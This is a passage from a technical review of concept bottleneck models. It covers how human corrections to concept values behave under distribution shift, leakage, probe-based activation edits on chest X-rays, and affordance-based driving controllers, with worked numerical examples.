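*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) does the opposite by penalising I(X; C), the information that the concepts hold about the input. On the bird data, this raised the accuracy of six types of concept model by 0.4 to 4.7 percentage points. On the animal data, accuracy changed by at most 1.3 points and sometimes fell. High accuracy therefore does not always require leakage. But the full bird and animal concepts are complete enough to identify the class, so these results do not refute the argument about "scales", which concerns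 tasks where the concepts are incomplete.

The weakness of this defence is that a penalty applied during training only ensures that corrections work on images like the training images. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges the legitimate concern that leakage may severely reduce the effect of corrections when the distribution shifts.

### Leakage poisoning

*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* is, as far as its authors know, the first study of corrections under distribution shift. They added noise to test images and then corrected the concepts. Even with every concept set to its true value, the concept embedding model was much less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones, whereas the plain model was not. They named this problem *leakage poisoning*.

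The knee example shows how it happens. Give the predictor a side channel, r(x):

grade = 0.2 + 1.0·c1 + 0.8·c2 + 0.5·r(x)

Suppose the true values are c1 = 2 for narrowing and c2 = 0.5 for bone spurs, and r stays near 0 on clean X-rays of similar knees. When a radiologist corrects c1 from 0.5 to 2, the grade rises from 1.1 to 2.6, as before.

Heavy noise in the same X-ray pushes r to −3, a value that never occurred in training. The radiologist can still make out the joint and again sets c1 to 2. The grade is 0.2 + 2.0 + 0.4 − 1.5 = 1.1. Every concept value is correct, but the grade is the same as it was for the clean image before the correction. The radiologist can't fix the grade by correcting r, because r has no name and no true value to look up.

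In a concept embedding model, this is harder to see. When a user marks narrowing as present, the model stops mixing embeddings and uses only the "present" one. But it computed that embedding from the noisy image, so the corrected concept still carries noise to the predictor. In a two-dimensional plot of the values that reach the predictor, the clean and noisy images formed separate groups, and they stayed separate after every concept had been corrected.

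In the plain model, each correction replaces a concept's doubtful value with a familiar constant, such as 1 for present, which is the same for every image. Once all the concepts are corrected, the predictor's input contains nothing computed from the image, so the predictor gives the same answer for the clean and noisy versions of a photograph. Accuracy therefore reaches the same final level on clean and noisy images, although this level is low if important concepts are missing.

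### A minimum standard for corrections

The researchers turned this into a requirement called *bounded intervenability*. Someone who never saw the image, but knew the corrected values, could still make an informed guess at the answer. A model that has the same values and the image as well should do no worse, however bad the image is. Let S be any set of concepts that a person corrects, c_S their true values and y the right answer. The requirement is:

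E_test[ P_model(y | x, c_S) ] ≥ E_data[ P(y | c_S) ]

The left side is the average probability that the model assigns to the right answer after the corrections, over test images that may come from any distribution. The right side is the average probability that an ideal guesser, given only c_S, would assign to the right answer on the original kind of data. If nobody corrects anything, the guesser knows only how common each answer is, so the requirement is easy to meet. It becomes stricter as the person supplies more concepts.

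The poisoned knee model fails this test. Someone given only c1 = 2 and c2 = 0.5 would guess a grade near 2.6, but the model also receives the X-ray and returns 1.1.

The requirement conflicts with the purpose of a side channel, which is to make up for missing concepts by passing information from the image to the predictor, even after a correction. On bad images, the model must block that information to meet the minimum standard. It can do both only if it has some way to distinguish bad images from others.

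### MixCEM, a side channel with a gate

The researchers' solution, *MixCEM*, judges the image by how uncertain the encoder is. They had noticed that concept predictions become much less certain on noisy images. The usual measure of uncertainty for a yes-or-no prediction with probability p is its entropy:

H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1.

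MixCEM gives each concept two fixed embeddings, for "present" and "absent", which are the same for every image. To each of these it adds a *residual* that it computes from the image, scaled down by the uncertainty:

embedding = fixed part + (1 − H(p))·residual

If the encoder is 99 per cent sure, H is about 0.08 and 92 per cent of the residual passes. If it is 60 per cent sure, H is about 0.97 and only 3 per cent passes, so the result is close to the fixed embedding and a correction works much as it does in a plain model.

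In the knee example, a single gate of this kind would multiply the side channel's contribution of −1.5 by 1 − H. If the encoder were 60 per cent confident, the corrected grade would be about 2.56 instead of 1.1. But if the noise left the encoder wrongly 99 per cent confident, the grade would be only about 1.22. The method relies on the encoder being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. After training, the researchers adjust the encoder's probabilities to better reflect how often it is right, but they do this without knowing what kinds of damaged image will come later.

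Training also prepares the predictor to work without the residuals. It includes a penalty for wrong answers computed from only the fixed embeddings and the true concept values, and it switches off residuals at random. In use, the model averages the answers from 50 copies of its concept layer, each with a different random set of residuals switched off.

On clean images, MixCEM was about as accurate as the concept embedding model. It classified 74.5 per cent of the birds and 88.7 per cent of the animals correctly on the incomplete tasks. For the main noise test, the researchers covered up to about a tenth of each image with random black and white specks. The six tasks in this test were the four bird and animal tasks, a face-recognition task with 256 people and six concepts, and a ten-class set of small photographs with 143 automatically chosen concepts.

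When the researchers corrected concepts on the noisy images, MixCEM was the only model with a side channel that usually stayed near or above the minimum standard. The largest gain came on the incomplete animal task, where it was up to about 48 percentage points more accurate than the concept embedding model. It was up to about 41 points ahead of a variant of that model trained specifically to respond to corrections. On the incomplete animal task and the faces, a fully corrected MixCEM beat the ideal guesser, so its residuals still supplied some useful information from the noisy images.

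It fell short of the standard on the small photographs and briefly on the faces. The researchers blame unreliable concept labels, which came from an automatic system in one case and from subjective human judgements in the other. They report similar benefits for blurred, shrunken and distorted images, and for a model trained on handwritten digits and tested on colour photographs of digits.

They also repeated Koh and colleagues' changed-background test with corrections added. When the backgrounds no longer matched the species and every concept in an incomplete set was corrected, MixCEM scored more than ten points higher than the variant trained for corrections.

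Without corrections, the gate helps much less, because it keeps a bad side channel from spoiling a correction but can't restore information the encoder didn't capture. With specks on 5 per cent of the pixels, MixCEM identified 29.7 per cent of the birds on the incomplete task and the concept embedding model 24.1 per cent. Both identified about 74 per cent on clean images.

The MixCEM paper describes two situations in which the model may fail. If an image is so damaged that even the expert can't recognise a concept, nobody can correct that concept, and some of the poisoned information may get through. When concepts are missing, correcting all the available ones does not always restore the accuracy the model has on clean images. MixCEM also needs more parameters than a concept embedding model and has more settings to choose.

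### Three different failures

A wrong answer on an unfamiliar image may come from a misread concept, a corrupted side channel or a predictor that errs when given the true value. The table shows each case for a knee whose correct grade is 2.6, with true values c1 = 2 and c2 = 0.5. In the last row, the predictor has learned to double the encoder's halved readings, as in the earlier example.

| What went wrong | Grade before c1 is set to 2 | Grade afterwards |
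|---|---|---|
| Encoder reads c1 as 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Encoder is right, but the side channel is at −3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Predictor expects halved readings | 2.6 | 4.6 |

A tester can separate these causes by first correcting every concept. If that fixes the answer, the encoder caused the error. If not, the tester can also hold the side channel at a value typical of clean images. If the answer is then right, the side channel was contributing to the error. If it is still wrong, the remaining possible causes are the predictor and gaps in the concepts. Several tests from 2026 focus on one of these causes.

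### How badly the readings go wrong

In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) measured how image damage changes concept values. They tested three models on ImageNet's everyday photographs and on the bird data. All three models use CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, to turn an image into a list of numbers. They then compute thousands of concept scores from that list and take a weighted sum of them. The researchers trained every part on clean images and ran each test image twice, once clean and once damaged. They used ten kinds of damage, including random noise, fog and missing patches, at five levels of severity.

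At the harshest level, the highest-scoring concept changed in 82–91 per cent of the ImageNet images and 89–100 per cent of the bird images, depending on the model. The models' average accuracy fell from 70–75 per cent to 27–35 per cent on ImageNet, and from 75–78 per cent to 16–29 per cent on the bird images.

A change in the top concept is a strict measure, because thousands of concepts may have nearly equal scores and a tiny shift can reorder them. But the rest of the ranking changed too, and on ImageNet, fewer than two of the top five concepts stayed in the top five on average.

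CLIP's own numbers changed much less. Even at the harshest level, the similarity between the clean and damaged versions averaged about 0.72, where 1 means the same direction. Much of the reordering arises in the step that prepares the concept scores for the weighted sum, which divides each score by its normal spread. In one photo of a sulphur-crested cockatoo, dead pixels lowered the main concept's score from 0.00066 to 0.00058. The normal spread of that score was only 0.00003, so after the division it fell from 4.4 to 1.6. The model's answer changed to American egret, although a person could still see the bird plainly. In this model, a warning system that monitored the overall size of the scores would have detected almost no change.

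Damage changed some concepts' scores more than others. Dropping the most affected concepts and retraining the final weighted sum raised accuracy at medium severity by 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet and by 1.8 to 9.5 on the birds. Dropping the same number at random never helped. Still, a weighted sum applied directly to CLIP's numbers, without any concepts, beat all three original models on both clean and damaged images.

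The study did not include corrections, so it does not show how many of these mistakes a person could repair. Each ImageNet model has 2,048 or more concepts, which is too many for anyone to check by hand, so the full recovery that is possible in principle with a plain bottleneck would not be achievable in practice.

### Whether concepts protect a model

In the changed-background test, concept models were more robust than a standard network. Later researchers disagreed over whether this robustness is general. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Interpretable but Fragile?* that those researchers had tested different kinds of change. They used an image generator with its own concept layer, which let them alter a picture in two ways. A *geometric* change slightly alters the list of random numbers from which the generator draws the picture. A *semantic* change flips some of the generator's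 concepts, such as a wing colour, before it draws the picture. Both change the image, not the concept values inside the classifier.

On generated birds, a concept model changed its answer more often than a standard classifier built on the same underlying network, at every strength of both kinds of change. Only the result for five flipped concepts remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. On ten easy everyday classes, both models almost always kept their answers.

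Under deliberate attack, the concept model resisted better than the standard one when the attacker could adjust the generator's random numbers, and worse when the attacker could adjust the model's concepts. The number of concepts made no consistent difference. With 27 concepts and the largest number of flips, the concept model changed 9.29 per cent of its answers and the standard one 9.42 per cent. With 36 concepts, the figures were 3.11 and 2.65 per cent.

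All of these tests used generated pictures on which the two models initially agreed, and the concept layers were added to already-trained networks. A model trained from the start with concepts might behave differently on real photographs. But the results give no reason to expect a concept layer by itself to make a model more robust.

### A formula that depends on the image

A side channel can also act through the weights on the concepts, rather than through an extra number in the predictor's input. De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, examined models that use the image to choose how to combine the concepts. One earlier design, LICEM, computes new weights for every input. In the knee example, it could give narrowing a weight of 1.0 for one X-ray and 0.3 for another. The user sees an ordinary weighted sum of named concepts. But if noise changes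 the weight from 1.0 to 0.1, setting narrowing to 2 adds 0.2 to the grade instead of 2.

De Santis and colleagues tested this on four tasks with numerical answers, including finding a pendulum's horizontal position and adding handwritten digits. They replaced each input with an even mixture of the original and random noise, then corrected a growing share of the concepts. Without corrections, LICEM's average error rose from less than 2 on ordinary inputs to about 100 on the noisy ones. It recovered poorly even when every concept was correct.

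The researchers' own models choose from a small, fixed list of formulas. Models whose formulas matched the true rule, such as 8·sin(angle) + 10 for the pendulum, did recover as the concepts were corrected. A fixed list limits the damage from noise, but the answer still depends partly on the image. In the handwritten sums, the concepts are the two digits, and the model must infer the operation from the image. If it mistakes a plus sign for a multiplication sign, correcting the digits to 3 and 4 will give 12 instead of 7.

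### Removing the background

If a model relies on misleading concepts, a natural response is to switch them off. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (Bénard, Arfib and colleagues, 2026) tries this on pictures made by pasting birds onto new scenes. The training pictures show landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, while the test set also includes the reverse combinations.

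The predictor applies a curve to each concept's value, instead of a single weight, and adds up the results. It uses about ten concepts for each class. The researchers sorted these by hand into bird concepts, such as "hooked seabird beak", and background concepts, such as "lake" and "harbor", and set the contribution of every background concept to zero. This is an override rather than a correction, because it applies whether or not the picture contains a lake.

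| Correct classifications | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.6% | 58.0% | 89.3% | 34.9% |
| Background concepts removed | 100.0% | 97.7% | 36.1% | 11.7% |
| Removed, then retrained | 98.9% | 68.1% | 82.7% | 41.3% |

Removing the background almost eliminated mistakes on landbirds over water, but accuracy on waterbirds collapsed in both settings. The model had started to call nearly everything a landbird. A made-up predictor shows why. Suppose it answers "waterbird" whenever this score is above zero:

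score = 2·(seabird beak) + 3·(water) − 2.5

A landbird over water scores 0.5, so the model wrongly classifies it as a waterbird. A waterbird over water scores 2.5. Removing the water term lowers the landbird's score to −2.5, which corrects the error. But it also lowers the waterbird's score to −0.5, so the model classifies it as a landbird even though the model's value for its beak is correct. Training set the threshold at 2.5 because water usually contributed to a waterbird's score.

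The harm depends on how much the predictor relies on each concept. Bénard and colleagues also tested photographs in which beds appeared with cats during training and with dogs afterwards. When they removed the misleading concepts, chiefly "cat", accuracy on beds fell from 78 per cent to zero for a model using a weighted sum, and from 87 to 82 per cent for their own model. On another task, the weighted-sum model had used "horse's foot" and "bird's foot" as evidence for frogs. Setting the contributions of clearly irrelevant concepts to zero lowered its overall accuracy from 96.4 to 85.1 per cent, and that of their model from 96.2 to 95.1 per cent. Part of that difference arose because the weighted-sum model had 13 such concepts to remove and their model had only five.

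Retraining the bird predictor without the background concepts restored most of the balance. It raised accuracy above the original model's level on both unfamiliar combinations, but lowered it by a few points on waterbirds over water. Even the retrained model recognised only 41.3 per cent of the waterbirds on land. Retraining also requires labelled data and loses the main convenience of an override, which is that it takes effect at once.

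## Chest X-rays: setting concepts in a classifier trained without them

Most classifiers have no concept layer, so a hospital would usually have to replace or convert its existing classifier before a radiologist could set "pneumonia" to true. In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) proposed setting concepts in the existing network by editing its activations. This worked on photographs of animals, but it had no useful effect on chest X-rays until they retrained part of the network.

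### Editing the activations

The method splits the network at a chosen inner layer. The layers up to that point turn the image x into a list of activations z, and the remaining layers act as the predictor f, so the network's answer is f(z). Setting a concept then takes three steps.

1. The researchers train a *probe*, q, a small separate model that predicts the concept values from z. This requires concept labels, but only for a validation set, a smaller group of images kept out of the network's original training.
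2. The user chooses a list of concept values, c'. Any concept the user leaves alone keeps the value that the probe predicted. A search then finds new activations, z', that minimise λ·L_C(q(z'), c') + d(z, z').
3. The remaining layers compute the new answer, f(z').

In the second step, L_C penalises differences between the probe's readings and the chosen values, and d is the distance between the old and new activations. The search starts at z and takes small steps that reduce the total.

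The number λ sets how much reaching the target matters compared with staying close to the original activations. In the steering example, the activations (2, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8) give a reading of 2. If the user wants 5 and both terms are squared differences, the best edit moves the activations along the probe's direction and closes λ/(1 + λ) of the gap. With λ = 0.8, the value in most of the experiments, the reading rises to about 3.3. With λ = 3.2, it rises to about 4.3.

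Higher values of λ made corrections more effective but activations less natural. On synthetic data, the edited activations mostly stayed among the original ones at λ = 0.2, but many lay outside them at 0.4. The usual setting is higher, at 0.8, so the main results probably depend partly on activations unlike any that f received in its original training. Grant and colleagues' warning about unnatural activations therefore applies here.

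The results also depend on the distance measure. Corrections improved the original network's answers on animal photographs when Laguna and colleagues used the straight-line distance between z and z', but made the answers slightly worse when they used the angle instead.

### Measuring the response and training for it

Laguna and colleagues call the benefit of such edits *intervenability*, and define it as the average fall in the output error:

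intervenability = average of [L_Y(f(z), y) − L_Y(f(z'), y)]

L_Y is again the penalty for missing the right answer, y. The average is over the images and the possible choices of concepts to set. In most of the experiments, a simulated user picked concepts at random and set them to their true values. If a correction raises the probability of the right answer from 0.5 to 0.8, the usual logarithmic penalty falls by about 0.47.

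A low score does not always indicate a fault. If the concepts are irrelevant to the answer, a good network should not use them. If the network already represents them almost perfectly, setting them to their true values adds nothing.

The definition also gives a training objective. In its general form, fine-tuning minimises the average of

(1 − β)·L_Y(f(z), y) + β·L_Y(f(z'), y)

Laguna and colleagues set β to 1, which leaves only the error after the edit. For each batch of validation images, the procedure sets a random half of the concepts to their true values, searches for z', and adjusts f to give the right answer from z'. The layers before z stay fixed, so the probe's readings remain valid.

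Fine-tuning thus trains f to respond to the changes that the probe produces. The fine-tuned classifier's response to an edit is not evidence that the original classifier used the concept.

### Results before and after fine-tuning

The synthetic data had 50,000 examples with 30 concepts that fully determined a yes-or-no answer. In a second version, 90 unlabelled concepts also affected the answer. Later studies of leakage used the same set of animal photographs.

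The X-rays came from two public collections, CheXpert from Stanford Hospital and MIMIC-CXR from a medical centre in Boston. After filtering, they contained 49,408 and 54,276 images, one per patient. The network predicted whether an X-ray showed any abnormal finding. *Federated Concept-Based Models* (2026) also uses this target, with the same 13 concepts. Twelve of the concepts are abnormalities, such as pneumonia or a fracture, and the other records medical devices. Correctly marking a single abnormality as present should therefore be almost enough to determine the answer.

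The table shows performance before anyone sets a concept. Each score is again the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The last column is for a *post-hoc* concept bottleneck model, which keeps the original network's early layers and adds a new predictor trained on the probe's readings.

| Data | Original network | Fine-tuned network | Concept bottleneck model | Post-hoc model |
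|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, complete concepts | 0.686 | 0.695 | 0.713 | 0.707 |
| Animals | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.988 | 0.996 |
| CheXpert | 0.785 | 0.819 | 0.786 | 0.819 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.789 | 0.808 | 0.765 | 0.801 |

In Laguna and colleagues' plots for the complete synthetic data, corrections improved the original network, but much less than they improved the concept bottleneck model. After fine-tuning, the original network roughly matched the concept bottleneck model. When concepts were missing, the original network was more accurate than the concept bottleneck model. Fine-tuning preserved this advantage and made the network respond better to corrections.

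Corrections also helped the original network on the animals, and after fine-tuning it outperformed the concept bottleneck model. The animal data is an easy test because its labels, like those in the bird data, describe the species. On the bird photographs, fine-tuning improved the network's response to corrections but visibly lowered its performance without them. The researchers attribute this to a weak link between the bird concepts and the network's activations.

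The researchers called the original network "not intervenable" on both X-ray collections. After fine-tuning, corrections clearly improved its answers, and it did better than the concept bottleneck model. Corrections to the post-hoc model had no effect or made it worse.

The fine-tuned network's higher X-ray scores in the table do not show that it relied on the concepts. The post-hoc model also scored 0.819 on CheXpert, although corrections did not help it. Retraining the last layers on images that the network had not memorised may explain much of the gain. This would also fit the finding that fine-tuning made the predicted probabilities less overconfident.

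Laguna and colleagues tried two simpler ways of using the same concept labels, and neither worked as well. One trained the network to predict the concepts alongside the answer, and the other fed the concept values into the later layers together with z. On the synthetic data, both networks gained less from corrections than the original, unmodified network did.

### When the reading changes but the answer does not

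A probe can read a concept accurately from activations that the classifier does not use. Suppose two activations both track fluid around the lungs and are equal on every natural X-ray, but the probe reads the second and the classifier uses only the first. Setting "fluid" to true changes only the second activation, so the probe detects fluid but the classifier's answer stays the same. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists this among the main challenges of probing, since probes detect correlations, which need not be causes.

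The X-ray results fit this explanation, although a poor probe could produce the same failure. On CheXpert, the probe's average ranking score for the concepts was 0.665, compared with 0.723 for the concept bottleneck model. On MIMIC-CXR, the scores were almost equal, at 0.743 and 0.744, but corrections still did not help the original network. Laguna and colleagues suggest that these networks may not rely strongly on the concepts.

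*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) later gave more direct evidence from image networks that count objects. It tested how well a probe could read the count from the activations for each part of an image, and how copying those activations from one image to another affected the network's answer. In the final layer, the probe read the count accurately from the activations for the objects, but copying them had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but copying had a strong effect.

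Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how ordinary training can push a probe towards activations that the network ignores. They break the activations down into uncorrelated directions and calculate the weight a linear probe gives to each:

weight = covariance with the concept ÷ (variance along the direction + k)

The number k comes from an optional penalty on large weights. Suppose the network uses a direction with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, and ignores one with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without the penalty, the probe's weights are 0.5 and 10, so an edit guided by the probe mostly moves the activations in the direction the network ignores. With k = 0.1, the weights are about 0.45 and 0.01.

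They tested this on Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, using probes for people's birth years. They took the activations for one person's name, replaced the component along the probe's direction with the same component from another person's name, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to match the second person's. The average squared error, in decades, was 13.7 with the unpenalised probe, the same as with no edit. It was 7.1 with a penalised probe and 6.4 with a direction trained on the effects of such edits.

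Testing the probe on new data does not always reveal the problem. In a second, much smaller network, the unpenalised probe was more accurate even on new data, yet edits along its direction barely changed the output. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the penalty by how well edits change the output. Their analysis covers numerical quantities, so it does not show that the same remedy would work for the yes-or-no concepts in the X-ray study.

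Models with built-in concepts can have a similar fault. In a version of the robot benchmark by Skirzyński and colleagues, one model replaced each corrected concept with a list of numbers that it had learned only to match its concept detector. It put every robot in the same class, and corrections rarely changed its answer. One perfect correction left its accuracy at 87.5 per cent, while the standard model's accuracy rose from 83.9 to 95.2 per cent.

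Laguna and colleagues address the problem by fine-tuning f to respond to the probe's edits. But they tuned and tested the network with the same editing method, and the X-ray concepts nearly determine the answer. The network could have learned that a certain kind of displacement means "abnormal" without distinguishing pneumonia from a fracture. Shuffling the concepts, as Shi and colleagues later did, would help test this.

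Another check uses a second probe that plays no part in the edit. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, trained such probes on separate data for BERT, an older language model. Its task was to choose a singular or plural verb for sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door". They scored each edit on two measures:

- *Completeness* is how closely the second probe's reading of the edited property matches the target. If the target is "plural" and the probe gives it a probability of 0.7, completeness is 0.7.
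- *Selectivity* is how little the readings of other properties change, in this case whether "keys" is plural.

The reliability score is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low if either measure is low. An edit with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3 scores 0.45. The methods compared included searches guided by a probe's gradient, much like the one used on the X-rays. None of the methods was reliable at every layer, but the more reliable edits changed the model's behaviour more.

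In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) edit a language model's activations without a probe, to make a chosen continuation more likely. The user chooses output words instead of setting a named concept.

### Harm hidden by an average

Intervenability is an average, so it can be good even when some corrections increase the error. If correcting pneumonia lowers the error by 0.3 and correcting fracture raises it by 0.1, the error still falls by 0.1 on average. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, measured the harm separately for each set of corrected concepts. In models with built-in concepts and a side channel, they found more harm when the concept set was incomplete.

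The harm can arise because a correction leaves the side channel unchanged, and f may predict wrongly from the new combination. Verghese and colleagues prove that this can happen even when a model comes arbitrarily close to meeting Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for benign leakage.

They also found that training a model to answer well when every concept is correct does not reliably stop its error from rising when a person corrects only a few. Adding a penalty for each further correction that raises the error greatly reduced this problem. Laguna and colleagues train on partial corrections by setting a random half of the concepts, but their objective doesn't penalise a harmful correction if others make up for it.

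### The cost of labels and the missing test

This approach mainly reduces the number of concept labels needed. The X-ray experiments used 80 per cent of the images for training and 10 per cent for validation. A concept bottleneck model needs concept labels for the training images, whereas the probe and fine-tuning need them only for the validation images, about 4,900 for CheXpert and 5,400 for MIMIC-CXR. With 13 concepts per image, that is still more than 60,000 labels per collection. An automatic system had extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports, which avoided manual labelling but may have introduced errors. A hospital without such reports would need people to label the images.

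Laguna and colleagues took the training, validation and test images for each experiment from the same collection. The Stanford and Boston X-rays have the same concepts and target, so one could fine-tune a model on one hospital's images and correct its concepts on the other's, but Laguna and colleagues do not report doing this. *V-CEM* tested corrections on unfamiliar inputs, as did De Santis and colleagues, but both used models with built-in concepts.

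Later work on existing classifiers has often attached a concept layer and edited its values to find and repair faults. *Intervening in Black Box* (2025) looks for and replaces concepts that lead a network to confuse classes. In *Beyond Explanation*, Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026) attach a concept layer to a frozen medical network, search for the smallest set of concept changes that turns a wrong answer into the right one, and retrain the final layer on the changed values. The search accepts any values that produce the right answer, so the edits are overrides.

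On 1,000 CheXpert X-rays with five possible findings, this retraining raised accuracy from 57 to 59 per cent. A comparison model without concepts, built on the same network, scored 53.7 per cent. Thapa and colleagues also tested ovarian ultrasound scans from outside the training distribution, where accuracy rose from 74.0 to 75.3 per cent, or about eight more correct answers out of 644. No clinician set any concepts in that test, so it measured the retrained model's own answers.

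## Driving by a few named measurements

Unlike an image classifier, which returns one answer per image, a driving system acts several times a second, and each action changes what its camera sees next, so an error in a concept value can grow or shrink over time. Some driving systems of the 2010s used a neural network to reduce the camera image to a handful of named measurements, such as the distance to the car ahead. A *controller*, a short set of formulas, then used those measurements to set the steering, throttle and brakes. The neural network is the encoder g, and the controller is the predictor f. Engineers wrote f by hand, so anyone who knows the formulas can calculate how it will respond to a given value.

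### Two early systems

Chen, Seff and colleagues (2015), in *DeepDriving*, trained a network on 484,815 screenshots from a racing game, recorded during 12 hours of human driving. It estimates 13 quantities for a road with up to three lanes:

- The angle between the car's heading and the road.
- For a car in its lane, the distances to four lane markings and to the nearest car ahead in each of three lanes.
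- For a car straddling a marking, the distances to three markings and to the nearest car ahead in each of two lanes.

The controller works out the car's distance from the centre of its lane and steers by this rule, in which C is a tuning constant:

steering = C × (angle − distance from lane centre ÷ road width)

*Conditional Affordance Learning for Driving in Urban Environments* (Sauer, Savinov and Geiger, 2018) extended the approach to town streets. A network estimates six quantities, and the controller receives these along with the car's speed and a direction from a navigation system.

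| Measurement | Possible values | Effect on the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle directly ahead | Yes or no | Brakes fully |
| Red traffic light | Yes or no | Brakes gently |
| Speed sign | None, 30, 60 or 90 km/h | Sets the speed limit |
| Distance to the car ahead | 0 to 50 m | Lowers the target speed |
| Angle to the road | −π to π radians | Steers |
| Distance to the centre line | −2 to 2 m | Steers |

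The car brakes for a red light only when the network's probability of a red light exceeds 0.9. The throttle then closes and the brake, on a scale from 0 to 1, is set to 0.2 × speed ÷ 30, with speed in km/h. If the car approaches a red light at 30 km/h and the network gives a probability of 0.85, the car drives on. If a person corrected the probability to 1, the brake would go to 0.2, then ease to 0.1 as the car slowed to 15 km/h. Raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.85 would have no effect, because both values are below the threshold. The threshold for obstacles is lower, at 0.7, because a collision is worse than an unnecessary stop.

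### Changing the target or changing the measurement

A *set point* is the value that a controller tries to bring a measured quantity to. In the steering rule of *DeepDriving*, the set point for the distance from the lane centre is zero. If a car is 1 m to the left of the centre on a road 8 m wide, the rule turns it until it points an eighth of a radian, about 7 degrees, back towards the centre. The angle shrinks with the distance, so the car straightens out as it approaches the centre.

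If someone held the measured distance at 1 m, the car would keep pointing 7 degrees to the right. At 72 km/h it would drift about 2.5 m sideways every second and soon leave the road.

The rule for following another car works through a target speed:

target speed = limit × (1 − exp(−c × gap ÷ limit) − d)

Here c and d are constants that the engineers choose. A second formula adjusts the throttle to bring the actual speed to the target. With a limit of 30 km/h, the gap measured in metres, and made-up constants c = 3 and d = 0.2, the target speed at a gap of 10 m is 13 km/h. If the car ahead also drives at 13 km/h, the gap stays at 10 m. If the car ahead slows and the gap shrinks to 5 m, the target falls to about 6 km/h. Behind a stationary car, the controlled car stops at a gap of about 2 m.

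A person who wants a larger gap can raise d to 0.4. The target speed at 10 m falls to 7 km/h, so the car drops back and settles about 18 m behind, where the target is again 13 km/h. The measured gap stays accurate throughout, and the car still slows when the one ahead does.

If we leave d at 0.2 but overwrite the measured gap with 30 m, the target speed rises to 22.5 km/h and the car accelerates towards the one in front. Because the value stays at 30 m, the controller receives no sign that the gap is closing. Once the car reaches its target speed, it covers the remaining distance in at most four seconds, unless the separate obstacle measurement triggers the brakes. Holding the gap at a cautious 5 m also fails, because the car then drives at about 6 km/h however far away the next car is.

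Sauer and colleagues made a change of this kind to produce some of their training data. In 10 per cent of the training episodes, they set the distance to the car ahead to zero to provoke rear-end collisions, so that the network would learn to recognise them. They presumably changed the gap that the car aimed for rather than the measured gap, because a measured gap of zero would stop the car under their own formula.

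Feedback also lets these systems tolerate inaccurate measurements. On unfamiliar tracks, Chen and colleagues' network had an average error of 4.7 m in estimating the distance to the car ahead in its own lane, and its estimates became noisy beyond 30 m. The car still drove at up to 72 km/h in the game without a collision, because the controller took a new measurement ten times a second and corrected scattered errors. The controller can't correct a persistent error, however. If the network always overestimated the gap by 5 m, the car in the example would settle 5 m behind the one in front instead of 10 m.

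### Unseen towns and weather

Sauer and colleagues tested their system in CARLA, a driving simulator with two towns. They trained the network in one town and tested it in both, using weather from training and weather not used in training. The hardest task involved several turns and other traffic. The table shows the percentage of drives on that task in which the car reached its destination in time.

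| Town and weather | Conventional pipeline | Imitation learning | Reinforcement learning | Six measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town, familiar weather | 77 | 83 | 7 | 83 |
| Training town, new weather | 89 | 82 | 2 | 82 |
| New town, familiar weather | 24 | 38 | 2 | 64 |
| New town, new weather | 44 | 42 | 4 | 64 |

The imitation learner and the reinforcement learner are end-to-end systems, which go directly from the image to the controls. The first learned by copying recorded driving and the second by trial and error. The imitation learner matched the six-measurement system in the training town but fell well behind in the new one. The conventional pipeline, which builds a detailed description of the scene before planning a route, did even worse than the imitation learner in the new town in familiar weather. Readable intermediate results are therefore not enough to make a system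 work in new places.

The six-measurement system had other advantages. Its network used several video frames at once, which reduced its error in the road angle by 74 per cent compared with single images. Its controller damped the steering to prevent swaying. The reinforcement learner was a weak baseline, and its own developers saw room for improvement.

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) introduced a harder benchmark, NoCrash, which counts any drive with a collision as a failure. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports that, in the training town and weather, the six-measurement system completed 81 per cent of drives on empty streets and 42 per cent in dense traffic. In the new town with new weather, the figures were 25 and 10 per cent. The network's readings were probably the main cause of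 the drop from 81 to 25 per cent, since the streets were empty in both cases and the controller's formulas and list of measurements do not depend on the town.

### Wrong measurements and missing variables

Sauer and colleagues traced some failures to particular measurements. In one kind of weather, tree shadows on the street in the new town distorted the estimated distance to the centre line, and the car occasionally drifted off the road. The car also mounted the pavement, mostly on right turns, which are sharper than left turns in CARLA. The picture therefore changes more between frames, which the researchers suspect made the measurements harder to estimate. With accurate measurements, the controller would presumably have steered correctly in both cases.

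Other failures happen because the list of measurements is incomplete. The obstacle measurement covers cars and pedestrians, but not railings or lamp posts. In the new town with new weather, the car drove an average of 6.7 km between collisions with pedestrians, compared with 2 km or less for its rivals, but it hit a static object about every 0.3 km, roughly as often as they did. Many of these collisions began with a steering error that took the car onto the pavement. Once it was there, correcting all six values would not have made the controller brake for a railing, because none of them covers railings.

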